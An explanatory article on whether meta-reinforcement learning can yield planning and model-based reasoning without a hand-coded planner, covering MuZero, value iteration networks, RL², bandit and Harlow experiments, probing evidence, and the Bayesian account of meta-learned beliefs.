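# Can meta-learning produce planning and model-based reasoning without a hand-coded planner?

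## What do meta-learning, planning and model-based reasoning mean here?

Meta-learning trains a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns each new task faster. In the version that matters most for planning, the network has a memory, and its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input) stay fixed after training, so it must store in memory anything it then learns about a new task. Planning means choosing what to do by working out where different courses of action would lead. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, engineers wrote the planning procedure themselves. Since about 2016, researchers have asked whether training alone, on enough tasks, can produce such a procedure. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as planning and how much help from the designer is allowed.

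### A small maze

For example, an agent (the program that picks the moves) might start at the foot of a T-shaped maze with six squares. One step up is a junction, where one arm of two squares runs left and another runs right. Food lies at the far end of the right arm. Entering that square earns 10 points and ends the run; every other step loses 1 point.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards of this sort, treats the maze as a Markov decision process. That consists of a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (the moves), and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state and reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of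 a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$, the best policy collects −1, −1 and +10 from the start, so the start has value 8, the junction 9, and the square beside the food 10. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$. At the junction, going right is worth 9 and going left is worth only 7, because the agent then has to walk back.

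A model-free agent stores a value for each action, such as 9 or 7, and takes the action with the highest value. It learns these values by trial and error. After each move, for instance, it might adjust that move's stored value towards the reward it just received plus the best stored value at the next square. This doesn't require any information about where the right arm leads. A model-based agent chooses what to do using a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict the consequences of actions.

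A model-based agent and one that relies on stored values behave differently when something changes. If the food is moved to the end of the left arm, the stored values still favour the right until enough unrewarded runs have lowered them. A model-based agent that knows where the food now is can compute the new route at once. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, simulated this in a larger grid by moving the goal after 40 episodes. The model-based agent, given the new rewards, adapted quickly, while an agent relying on stored values had no means of doing so. This flexibility takes more computation, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks.

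### Two loops of learning

The food now changes arms from one maze to the next. In the outer loop of meta-learning, a slow training process runs the network through thousands of mazes and adjusts its weights so that it collects more food. In the inner loop, the network runs through one maze repeatedly with its weights fixed. It tries the left arm, finds nothing, and goes to the right arm on later runs. When the tasks are reinforcement learning problems like these, and the network receives its past actions and rewards as input, the method is called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL.

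The inner loop relies on one of two main kinds of memory. A recurrent network keeps a set of activations, its hidden state, and updates it with each new input: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps earlier inputs available and learns which of them to use at each step. Irie and Lake (2024) point out in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* that an ordinary transformer stores earlier inputs automatically, whereas a network with a fixed-size memory has to learn what to store. In a language model, inner-loop adaptation is called in-context learning.

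None of this requires planning yet. If the food is always in one of two places, the network can learn a response for each place in the outer loop and use the inner loop to find out which one applies. This is latent-state inference, in which the network works out which of a few hidden situations it is in and applies the response it has already learned for that situation. Its behavior looks like quick, sensible learning, but the network doesn't have to predict where the arms lead.

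### Planning, habit and planning in advance

Planning therefore needs a definition that excludes ready-made responses. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three conditions for decision-time planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them in what it does. In the T-maze, the agent would need to represent both "up, left, left" and "up, right, right" internally, predict that only one of them ends in food, and choose its moves based on that comparison.

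Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model, meaning a separate part of the system. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences somehow. They needed to, because under the older definition a network without a separate model could not count as planning, whatever it computed internally. But the looser definition depends heavily on the second condition, since a network might hold one route and later swap it for another without having predicted anything about either.

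A stored habit fails the test because it involves no candidate routes. Planning done before the decision, which researchers call background planning, also fails. In Dyna, a method Richard Sutton published in 1991, an agent learns a model of its world and uses it between decisions to generate imagined experience, which trains an ordinary model-free policy. When the agent reaches the junction, it looks up an answer it worked out earlier, which is out of date if the food has just moved.

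### What counts as hand-coded

A hand-coded planner is a search procedure, simulator or rollout routine (one that plays out imagined moves) that designers build into a system. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, had both a tree search and a perfect simulator of the game built in. During search, it used the rules to update the position, list the legal moves and recognise when a game had ended.

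Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe, keeps the search and learns the rest. One learned function turns recent observations into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A third reads off a suggested policy and a value. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of imagined futures, one simulation at a time. Starting from the present, it walks down the tree, taking at each point the action with the highest score:

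$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far, $P$ is the learned policy's probability for the action, $N$ is the number of earlier visits, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the visits. The second term steers the search towards promising moves it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the search calls the learned model once, adds a new state, and passes the predicted rewards and value back up the path to update the averages. After 800 such simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero picks a move according to how often the search visited it.

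Engineers wrote this search procedure, but the model of the world it uses is learned entirely in training. The model's hidden states do not have to resemble the real board, as long as they yield good predictions of reward, value and policy.

MuZero also shows how planning can turn into habit. In Atari it played well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing actions directly from the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had learned to capture the benefits of search. Such a system may play like a planner without doing any planning when it chooses a move.

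Value iteration networks build in a different procedure. Value iteration sweeps repeatedly over all the states, resetting each state's value to the highest total that any move from it gives, counting the move's reward plus the value of the next state. In the T-maze, the first sweep gives the square beside the food a value of 10, the second gives the junction 9, and the third gives the start 8. The network learns its own local model of the world, but its layers are designed to carry out these sweeps. Andreas, Stern and Klein objected in *Learning to Plan Without a Planner*, a short 2016 workshop paper, that exact procedures of this kind exist for only a few simple sorts of world and that someone has to specify them in advance.

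Bush and colleagues sort planning agents by how much of the world model and how much of the search comes from the designer. Adding value iteration networks and plain networks to their scheme gives roughly this order:

| System | World model | Search procedure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Supplied as the rules of the game | Hand-written tree search |
| MCTSnet | Supplied | Tree search with some parts learned |
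| MuZero | Learned, as a separate component | Hand-written tree search |
| Value iteration network | Learned, as a separate component | Fixed sweeps built into the layers |
| Convolutional recurrent network with extra steps of computation | No separate component | None |
| Plain recurrent network or transformer | No separate component | None |

The order in the middle is debatable. MCTSnet has more of the environment model built in than MuZero but less of the search procedure, so the two don't quite fit on a single scale.

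The bottom rows also involve design choices. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which amounts to assuming that what holds in one place holds in another. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) counts this as built-in knowledge, though of a very generic kind. It helps considerably on a grid, where each square's memory updates from its neighbours. If the designer also lets the network repeat that update several times before each move, the wiring is close to what value iteration needs, though the network still has to learn the update rule in training. Memory is a design choice too, since a network without it could not carry anything over from an earlier run. It can therefore be fairly clear that a system has no hand-coded planner, but its architecture is always hand-coded to some degree.

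A hand-coded planner can also help through the training data. Andreas and colleagues gave their network a recurrent "thinking" phase before it began to act, with no search written into it. In one version of the experiments the network learned from reward, and in another it imitated an optimal planner built for the task. The second network ran without that planner but had learned from its output, so it would be misleading to count its success as planning that arose from reward alone.

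### Three grades of evidence

Suppose we want to know whether a trained network that does well in mazes it has never seen is planning. Three kinds of evidence bear on three different claims: that the network behaves as if it plans, that it represents future steps internally, and that those representations cause its actions.

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect. An experimenter can move the food, or allow extra computation before the first move and see whether the score goes up. In a maze task, Andreas and colleagues compared their thinking network, which had eight layers of thinking and four of acting, with "reflex" networks that did the same amount of computation at every step. The thinking network scored 68.2, against 59.2 for a reflex network of eight layers and 46.8 for one of twelve. This is decent, if preliminary, evidence that computing before acting helps, but it doesn't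 show what the network computed.

Adapting quickly when food is moved does not prove that an agent is planning. In Jensen's simulation, another agent adapted fast without simulating any futures. It used a successor representation, a stored table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state from every other. Multiplying this table by the new rewards gives the new values. This method fails when the reward appears somewhere the old policy rarely went, so a careful behavioural test can rule it out, but no such test can rule out every shortcut that nobody has thought of.

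To find out what a network represents, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given quantity from the network's activations. For example, a probe might predict which way the agent will turn at the junction while the agent is still at the foot of the T. Because the probe could be solving the maze itself, Bush and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board as a baseline. If a probe on the activations succeeds, the information is there in a readable form, but the network may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is there, because most probes are linear and a network can store information in other ways.

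In an intervention, researchers change the agent's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. If adding the pattern for "left" sends the agent left, and adding random patterns of similar size mostly does not, then the representation plays a part in causing the behaviour. This is the strongest of the three, but it does not establish planning, because altering the activations that encode a stored habit would redirect the agent just as well. Intervention tests the third of the conditions that Bush and colleagues set, influence on action, but provides little evidence about the second, evaluation. Evidence of evaluation would be that the represented route changes because its consequences got worse. For example, a wall drops across the right arm, and the probe detects a different route before the agent has moved. Bush and colleagues looked for evidence on all three conditions in a network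 that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so their study is more informative about planning than a high score would be.

### Where the dispute came from

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016; published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017) distinguished two views of intelligence. One treats learning as finding patterns that predict a label or a reward, and the other treats it as building models of the world that a person can use to explain what happened, imagine what didn't happen, and plan. They argued that human thought is fundamentally of the second kind and that the neural networks of the day mostly did the first. People also have, from early in life, what Lake and colleagues called "start-up software", such as the infant's expectation that objects persist and that other people have goals. People also learn to learn, so experience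 with old tasks speeds up learning new ones.

Lake and colleagues described themselves as "agnostic" about where the ingredients come from. They allowed that future networks might have more structure built in or might learn it from related tasks.

Botvinick and colleagues, a group at DeepMind, agreed that intelligence needs rich internal models. But they objected to agnosticism about where the models come from, because it lets designers write them in by hand. They doubted that this would work across many domains, since designers can borrow from mature sciences to model physics and other minds, but not to model Japanese cuisine or ice skating. In reply to the complaint that neural networks need a lot of prior training, they noted that a designer who supplies a ready-made model also draws on a lifetime of "pretraining". They preferred agents that learn both their models and the procedures for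 using them, so that the two can develop to fit each other, and they suggested learning to learn as a way to give agents prior knowledge without writing it by hand.

The argument about ice skating seems right, but it concerns what designers can manage.

 

Botvinick and colleagues may well be right about where hand-design will reach its limits, but this does not show that training will succeed in its place. They conceded that work on training a model and its control procedures together was still at an early stage.

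Lake himself later made much of the case for the learned route. Irie and Lake argue that neural networks often fail at a skill because their training neither rewards it nor lets them practise it. Meta-learning can provide both the reward and the practice. Each training episode has worked examples $S$, queries $X$ and target answers $Y$, and the outer loop adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise $p_\theta(Y \mid S, X)$. For example, in one episode "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B, and the network has to answer that "skip twice" means A A. The next episode shuffles the meanings, so memorising them in the weights doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to combine whatever meanings the examples give it.

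Their case was weaker for multi-step reasoning, the skill closest to planning. In 2024 they noted that researchers had not yet studied it in an explicitly meta-learning setting, and that the worked examples were usually missing. They also acknowledged that a network that has practised breaking down some kinds of problem will probably not cope with very different ones, and that people still have to engineer the episodes. Some of the designer's work therefore shifts from building a planner to choosing tasks. In the T-maze, for example, if the designer moves the food between two arms but never changes the walls, latent-state inference can solve the problem.

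## How can a network with frozen weights keep learning?

When a trained network turns right in the T-maze after finding the left arm empty, only its hidden state has changed since the first run. The weights act roughly like a program, and the hidden state like the data it works on. Nobody writes this program, so the hard part is for the outer loop to find weights that use a record of past attempts to make better ones.

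### Learning from the previous answer

Researchers knew by 1990 that a network with fixed weights could learn in this way. Early automatic methods for finding such networks used genetic algorithms, which need too much computation when a network has many weights. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used gradient descent, the ordinary training method for neural networks, which adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

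Most of the novelty in Hochreiter and colleagues' work was in how they arranged the data. Each training sequence came from one function $f$, and the next sequence used a different function. At step $j$ the network received an input $x(j)$ and had to output $y(j) = f(x(j))$. It also received $y(j-1)$, the correct answer to the previous step, because without it the network could not have identified the function. They could not supply the current answer, because the network would have learned to copy it. Errors counted at every step, so the network could only do well by identifying each new function quickly.

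One set of tasks contained the sixteen functions that take two true-or-false inputs and return true or false, such as AND and OR. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), a companion paper, reports that the trained network needed about ten steps to learn a new one. This is close to the best possible, because random draws take a little over eight steps on average to show all four possible pairs of inputs. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables, with six random coefficients, from about 35 examples.

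Of the recurrent networks tested, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded. An LSTM has memory cells that hold a value unchanged until learned "gates" let new information in. In simpler recurrent networks, early examples tend to fade or get distorted before the network can use them.

The outer loop also affected how the network learned. When Hochreiter and colleagues trained the network on 64 examples of each function from another family, it learned a new function in about 10 steps. With 1,000 examples of each, it took about 50 steps but ended up more accurate, because early errors made up a smaller share of the total error.

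Younger and colleagues examined what the networks stored in their memory cells. The network that had learned the sixteen true-or-false functions stored a four-digit binary code for the function it was facing, which is nearly pure latent-state inference. Another network, trained on functions with three adjustable parameters, stored three continuous values. The network for quadratic functions produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the step number. Younger and colleagues believed the network used this signal to give early errors more influence, which would resemble a learning rate that falls over time, but they didn't alter the signal to see whether the network's learning changed.

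### From answers to rewards

In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent the correct answer, so it has to explore as well as remember. An agent that finds no food in the left arm of a maze learns nothing about the right arm unless it already knows that the food must be in one of the two.

Two groups adapted the 2001 method to this problem. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, gave a recurrent network its previous action and reward in place of the previous answer. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did much the same and added a flag that marks the end of a run. The network needs both the action and the reward because a reward is of little use without the action that led to it.

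The procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample a task $m$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of Markov decision processes, such as T-mazes with food in either arm.
2. Reset the hidden state, so that nothing carries over from the previous task.
3. Let the network act. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action and its last reward, updates its hidden state, and picks an action.
4. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that total reward goes up.
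5. After many tasks, freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks from the same distribution or a slightly altered one, resetting the hidden state before each.

An ordinary policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ depends on the current state alone. Here the policy depends on everything that has happened since the last reset:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_t), \qquad \mathcal{H}_t = (x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t)$$

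The $x$'s are observations, the $a$'s actions and the $r$'s rewards, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The network compresses this history into its hidden state, whose update now also takes in the last action and reward: $h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. The outer loop looks for the weights that maximise expected reward across tasks:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_t \gamma^t r_t \right]$$

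Once training ends, $\pi_\theta$ is a fixed function, and the network's behavior changes only because the history it depends on gets longer. (Researchers disagree about how surprising this is, and the Bayesian explanation of it bears on that disagreement.)

The sum covers the whole task, which may consist of several runs. Duan and colleagues keep the hidden state from one run to the next and reset it only when the maze changes. In the T-maze, a run straight to the food earns 8 points, and a run that tries the wrong arm first earns 4. Over ten runs, an agent that remembers where the food was can expect 78 points: 6 on the first run and 8 on each of the others. An agent that guesses every time can expect 60. The outer loop therefore favours weights that preserve useful information from the first run.

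Both groups used model-free algorithms in the outer loop. Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. If a trained network uses a world model, that model didn't come from this algorithm. The learned procedure may also be hard to locate. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the split between inner and outer stages in RL² is theoretical, since a single recurrent network represents the policy.

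### Slot machines

The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines, or arms, that each pay out with an unknown probability. The agent has to divide its pulls between finding out which arm is best and pulling the one that looks best so far. Pulling an arm doesn't change what any arm will do later, so the agent has no route to plan.

Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM with 48 units on two-armed bandits. In each of 20,000 training episodes, they drew the two payout probabilities independently between 0 and 1 and gave the network 100 pulls. They then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. They measured its regret, the expected reward it lost by pulling the worse arm:

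$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t} \right)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$.

The network had lower regret than two standard hand-designed methods, UCB (upper confidence bound) and Thompson sampling. UCB adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm, based on the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The network did worse than the Gittins index, which gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Duan and colleagues describe that index as optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards, so in a game of 100 pulls it is a very strong benchmark but not quite an upper limit on performance.

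These results are close to the method's best, because the curves average the top five of 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning rate and discount factor. Wang and colleagues chose the five on half of the test bandits and plotted their results on the other half, which guards against choosing settings that did well by luck. A typical setting would presumably still do worse.

In a control experiment, the network's performance fell to chance when the reward was removed from its input. This indicates that the adaptation depends on the history the network receives.

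Duan and colleagues tested their network on larger bandit problems with 50 arms. With only 10 pulls, its total reward averaged 6.8, against 6.5 for the Gittins index. With 500 pulls, it did worse than the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 against 463.7. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's pulls, and it matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent a better procedure than reinforcement learning had found, so a failure in such experiments may be a failure of the outer loop.

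#### What the training tasks leave behind

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues linked the two arms so that their payout probabilities added up to 1. A loss on one arm is then evidence for the other. Networks trained on linked arms did about as well on them as the Gittins index, and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, presumably because they still treated each result as information about both arms.

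In one version of the bandit task, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Either the left arm or the right arm is better, and a single running tally can distinguish the two cases. The tally rises by 1 after a win on the left or a loss on the right, and falls by 1 after a loss on the left or a win on the right. Each rise triples the odds that the left arm is better, and each fall divides them by 3, so the rule is to pull left whenever the tally is above zero. A network could learn this rule in the outer loop and apply it to every new bandit without predicting anything further ahead. Wang and colleagues did not establish whether their network did this.

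The learned procedure transferred to some extent. Networks trained on a gap of 0.75 against 0.25 also did well when the gap was 0.6 against 0.4, but those trained on the narrow gap did relatively poorly on wider ones.

The inner loop can also differ quite sharply from the algorithm that trained it. In another experiment the payout probabilities changed during an episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others, and the network had only its rewards to tell it which kind it was in. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to its choices, in which the estimated value $V$ moves towards each new reward $r$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

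$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

The best-fitting $\alpha$ was higher in episodes with frequent changes, so the network was in effect adjusting its own learning rate after the outer loop had stopped. The rule described the network's behavior only approximately, and the fit improved after allowing for choices that the rule didn't explain.

### Paying for information

Another of the bandits comes closer to planning because its best first move looks bad. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that the target is arm 2. The target changes between episodes, but the eleventh arm is always the informative one.

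On the first pull, the informative arm pays 0.55 on average and each of the others pays $(5 + 9 \times 1)/10 = 1.4$. But after pulling the informative arm, the agent can collect 5 on every remaining pull:

$$0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$$

The alternative is to try the other arms one by one and stay with the target once it turns up. Finding it on the first pull gives a total of 25, on the second 21, then 17, 13 and 9. Each of these has a probability of one in ten. Half the time, the agent doesn't find the target at all and collects 5. The expected total is

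$$\frac{25 + 21 + 17 + 13 + 9}{10} + \frac{5}{10} \times 5 = 8.5 + 2.5 = 11.0$$

The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then pulled the target arm every time. Thompson sampling, even with the correct payout distribution, searched through the possible targets instead, because it only pulls arms that might pay the most and the informative arm never does. UCB did even worse because it tried every arm once, even after it had found the target.

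In effect, this is planned information-gathering. The network gives up 0.85 of expected reward on the first pull and more than recovers it over the next four. But the behavior doesn't show how the network chooses its pulls. Since the informative arm is always arm eleven, pulling it first could be a fixed habit. The second step could be a lookup table with ten entries, one for each reward that arm can give, and Wang and colleagues made this easier by giving the network a separate input for each size of reward. The outer loop could have found this sequence by trial and error over many training episodes, leaving the network nothing to evaluate when it acts.

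Telling a trained network that it has one pull left could help show whether it evaluates consequences or acts out of habit. An agent that evaluates consequences would skip the informative arm, because the information would be worthless, while one acting out of habit would pull it anyway. Skipping the arm would still be only behavioural evidence, and if training had included episodes of different lengths, the network might have learned a separate habit for each length.

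### Random worlds and mazes

In bandits, the agent's actions don't affect which state it faces next. Duan and colleagues also tested their networks on randomly generated Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions, where each action leads to other states with unknown probabilities. Each run lasted ten steps. Most of the hand-designed algorithms used for comparison were model-based, meaning they estimated the transitions and rewards from experience, then computed a good policy for the estimated model.

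| Runs in each world | Total reward, RL² | Total reward, best hand-designed rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 |
| 50 | 936.1 | 930.7 |
| 75 | 1428.8 | 1449.2 |
| 100 | 1913.7 | 1973.9 |

Duan and colleagues' explanation suggests that the network kept up with explicit planners without planning itself. Describing one of these worlds takes 140 numbers, and ten runs are too few to estimate them well, so they think the network gained by settling on good actions sooner than its rivals did. Its advantage appeared when there was too little data to build an accurate model, and disappeared as the amount of data grew.

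They also trained a network to find a target in mazes, using images of the view from inside. It had two runs in each small maze, with the layout and target unchanged between them. In new small mazes, its successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of these mazes, and in 71.4% of mazes larger than those used in training. Sometimes the network failed to retain the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights. The shorter second runs are good evidence that the network carried information from one run to the next. It might have stored a map, or only enough about the target's location to shorten the search.

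Wang and colleagues discuss a navigation experiment that is closer to the T-maze. The layout never changed, and the goal was in one of four alcoves. A trained agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time in an episode and about 30 each time after that, while a network without memory didn't improve. Latent-state inference is enough to explain the improvement, since there were only four possible goals and one layout.

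### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects. One covered food and the other covered an empty well. The objects swapped sides at random between trials, but the food stayed with the same object. After a set number of trials, Harlow brought out two new objects. With enough practice, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with each new pair and picked the right object every time after that.

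Wang and colleagues rebuilt this as a task on a simulated screen. The agent first had to look at a cross in the centre, which earned 0.2 points. Two photographs then appeared, and it chose one by turning its view towards it. One photograph was worth 1 point and the other −1, regardless of position, throughout an episode of up to ten trials. For the test, the researchers froze the weights and used photographs the network had never seen.

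Like the monkeys, the successful networks chose the rewarded photograph from the second trial on, whichever one they had picked first. A tally would be enough for linked bandits, but here the network has to remember something about an unfamiliar picture and connect it with its role in the task. It can then use a very simple rule, choosing the same picture after a reward and the other one after a penalty. A network can learn this rule in the outer loop and apply it without comparing possible futures.

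Most training runs fell short of the best possible performance, even with the best settings Wang and colleagues found. They trained networks with those settings from 100 random starting points, or seeds. Networks with two stacked LSTMs reached the best possible performance on 43% of seeds, and networks with a single LSTM did so on 26%.

### Botvinick's three conditions

Matthew Botvinick, who co-authored the DeepMind work, has named three conditions for this kind of learning to appear. The system needs a memory, which doesn't have to be a recurrent network. A reinforcement learning algorithm must train the weights that control the memory, and training must consist of a series of related tasks. He thinks a system that meets these conditions will develop a second learning algorithm whether or not anybody intended it.

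Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) make a similar claim about the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They propose that the chemical messenger dopamine drives slow learning that adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, and that the network's activity then becomes a separate, faster learning algorithm. They call the conditions together "sufficient to produce a form of 'meta-learning'".

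"Sufficient" seems too strong as a prediction about any particular training run, given how many seeds failed on the Harlow task. The conditions also leave some requirements unstated. Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper listed the previous action and reward among the ingredients, and their bandit networks performed at chance without the reward input. The memory must also hold information long enough, which the simpler networks of 2001 failed to do.

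The tasks also have to differ in a way that calls for different behavior. Duan and colleagues include this condition in their argument that the agent must adapt. A network trained on thousands of T-mazes that differed only in wall color, with the food always on the right, could collect every reward by learning to turn right.

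## Why would training on many tasks produce a model of the world?

When the food lies sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, a network that always turns right loses reward in half of its mazes. To do better, it has to carry forward information from what it has already seen. The best information to carry forward is what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would believe about the task. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report that first appeared in 2019, derives this result for networks that predict and extends it to networks that act.

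### Predicting a coin

Suppose each training episode uses a new coin. The trainer draws the coin's probability of landing heads, $\theta$, from a distribution $P(\theta)$ and tosses the coin several times, which gives a sequence $\tau$. Before each toss, a network with memory, which is never given $\theta$, outputs a probability for heads. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up. A prediction of 0.9 for heads gives a loss of about 0.1 if the coin lands heads and 2.3 if it lands tails.

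Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability the network gives to a whole sequence, found by multiplying its predictions for the separate tosses. Its average penalty is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\,[-\log \pi(\tau)] = -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau)$$

where $P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) P(\tau \mid \theta)$ is how often the sequence turns up across all coins. The bias drops out because the penalty depends only on the tosses. The same quantity can be split in two:

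$$L(\pi) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau) + \sum_\tau P(\tau) \log \frac{P(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}$$

The network has no influence on the sum on the left. The sum on the right, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi(\tau) = P(\tau)$ for every sequence. The network therefore does best by matching the overall frequencies, and its prediction for the next toss $x_t$, given the earlier tosses $x_{<t}$, is then

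$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

This is the Bayesian posterior predictive. Each possible bias implies a prediction, and the formula averages these predictions, weighting each bias by its probability given the tosses so far.

The network can learn to make Bayesian predictions from the training data, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it. Among episodes that begin with three heads, coins that favour heads are overrepresented by exactly the factor that Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns how often the next flip is heads in these episodes has therefore learned the Bayesian prediction.

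If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the answer is very simple. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of another head is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after a single head, and 8/12 after seven heads in ten. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the hidden state only needs to track two counts. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts.

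Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one the theory predicts. Heads followed by tails led to about the same place in the lattice as tails followed by heads.

The training distribution acts as the prior, the probabilities a Bayesian starts with. Suppose that each training coin lands heads with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, and that both kinds are equally common. After seven heads in ten tosses, the odds are 81 to 1 that the coin favours heads. A network trained on these coins should then predict heads with probability of about 0.74, instead of the 0.67 that would be best if all biases were equally likely. It would also be wrong about a fair coin, because none of its training coins were fair.

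The derivation assumes that some setting of the weights can produce the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". When the order of events matters and no two histories are equivalent, the number of cases a network has to distinguish can grow exponentially with episode length.

### Beliefs as part of the state

An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so it needs more than good predictions. In a maze whose layout it doesn't know, the square it is standing on doesn't determine the best move. The best move also depends on the agent's belief $b$, which gives a probability to each possible task $\theta$. If we treat the square and the belief together as the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, although a very large one:

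$$V(s,b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{s',r} p_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s', b')\bigr]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the rule for how the world responds in task $\theta$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent sees the result of its action. By Bayes' rule, $b'(\theta)$ is proportional to $b(\theta)\,p_\theta(s', r \mid s, a)$. A policy that achieves this maximum is Bayes-optimal.

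The equation includes exploration without any special bonus for it, since an action can raise future reward by improving the belief. For example, suppose that one slot machine always pays 0.6. Another pays 1 every time in half of the episodes and nothing in the rest. With one pull left, the agent should take the certain 0.6, because the uncertain machine is worth only 0.5 on average. With two pulls, trying the uncertain machine first is worth

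$$0.5 + (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = 1.3$$

compared with 1.2 for taking the certain payment twice. The agent gives up 0.1 on the first pull and gains an average of 0.2 on the second, because by then it knows which machine to use.

What the network learns depends on the training signal. Ortega and colleagues also consider training a network to imitate experts who already know which task they are in. This produces Thompson sampling, the method that never pulled the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit. An expert who knows where the reward is never has to give up reward to find it, so the training data contains no examples of giving up reward for information. Training on reward can produce this behavior, but it makes the learning problem considerably harder.

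### Amortisation

Computing $V(s,b)$ directly means looking ahead over every action, every result and every later belief. Doing this before each move would clearly be planning. But a network can behave the same way without doing the calculation, by storing the responses it would produce. In the example with two slot machines, the network needs only a few stored responses: start with the uncertain machine, stay with it if it pays, and switch if it doesn't. The outer loop can find these by trial and error.

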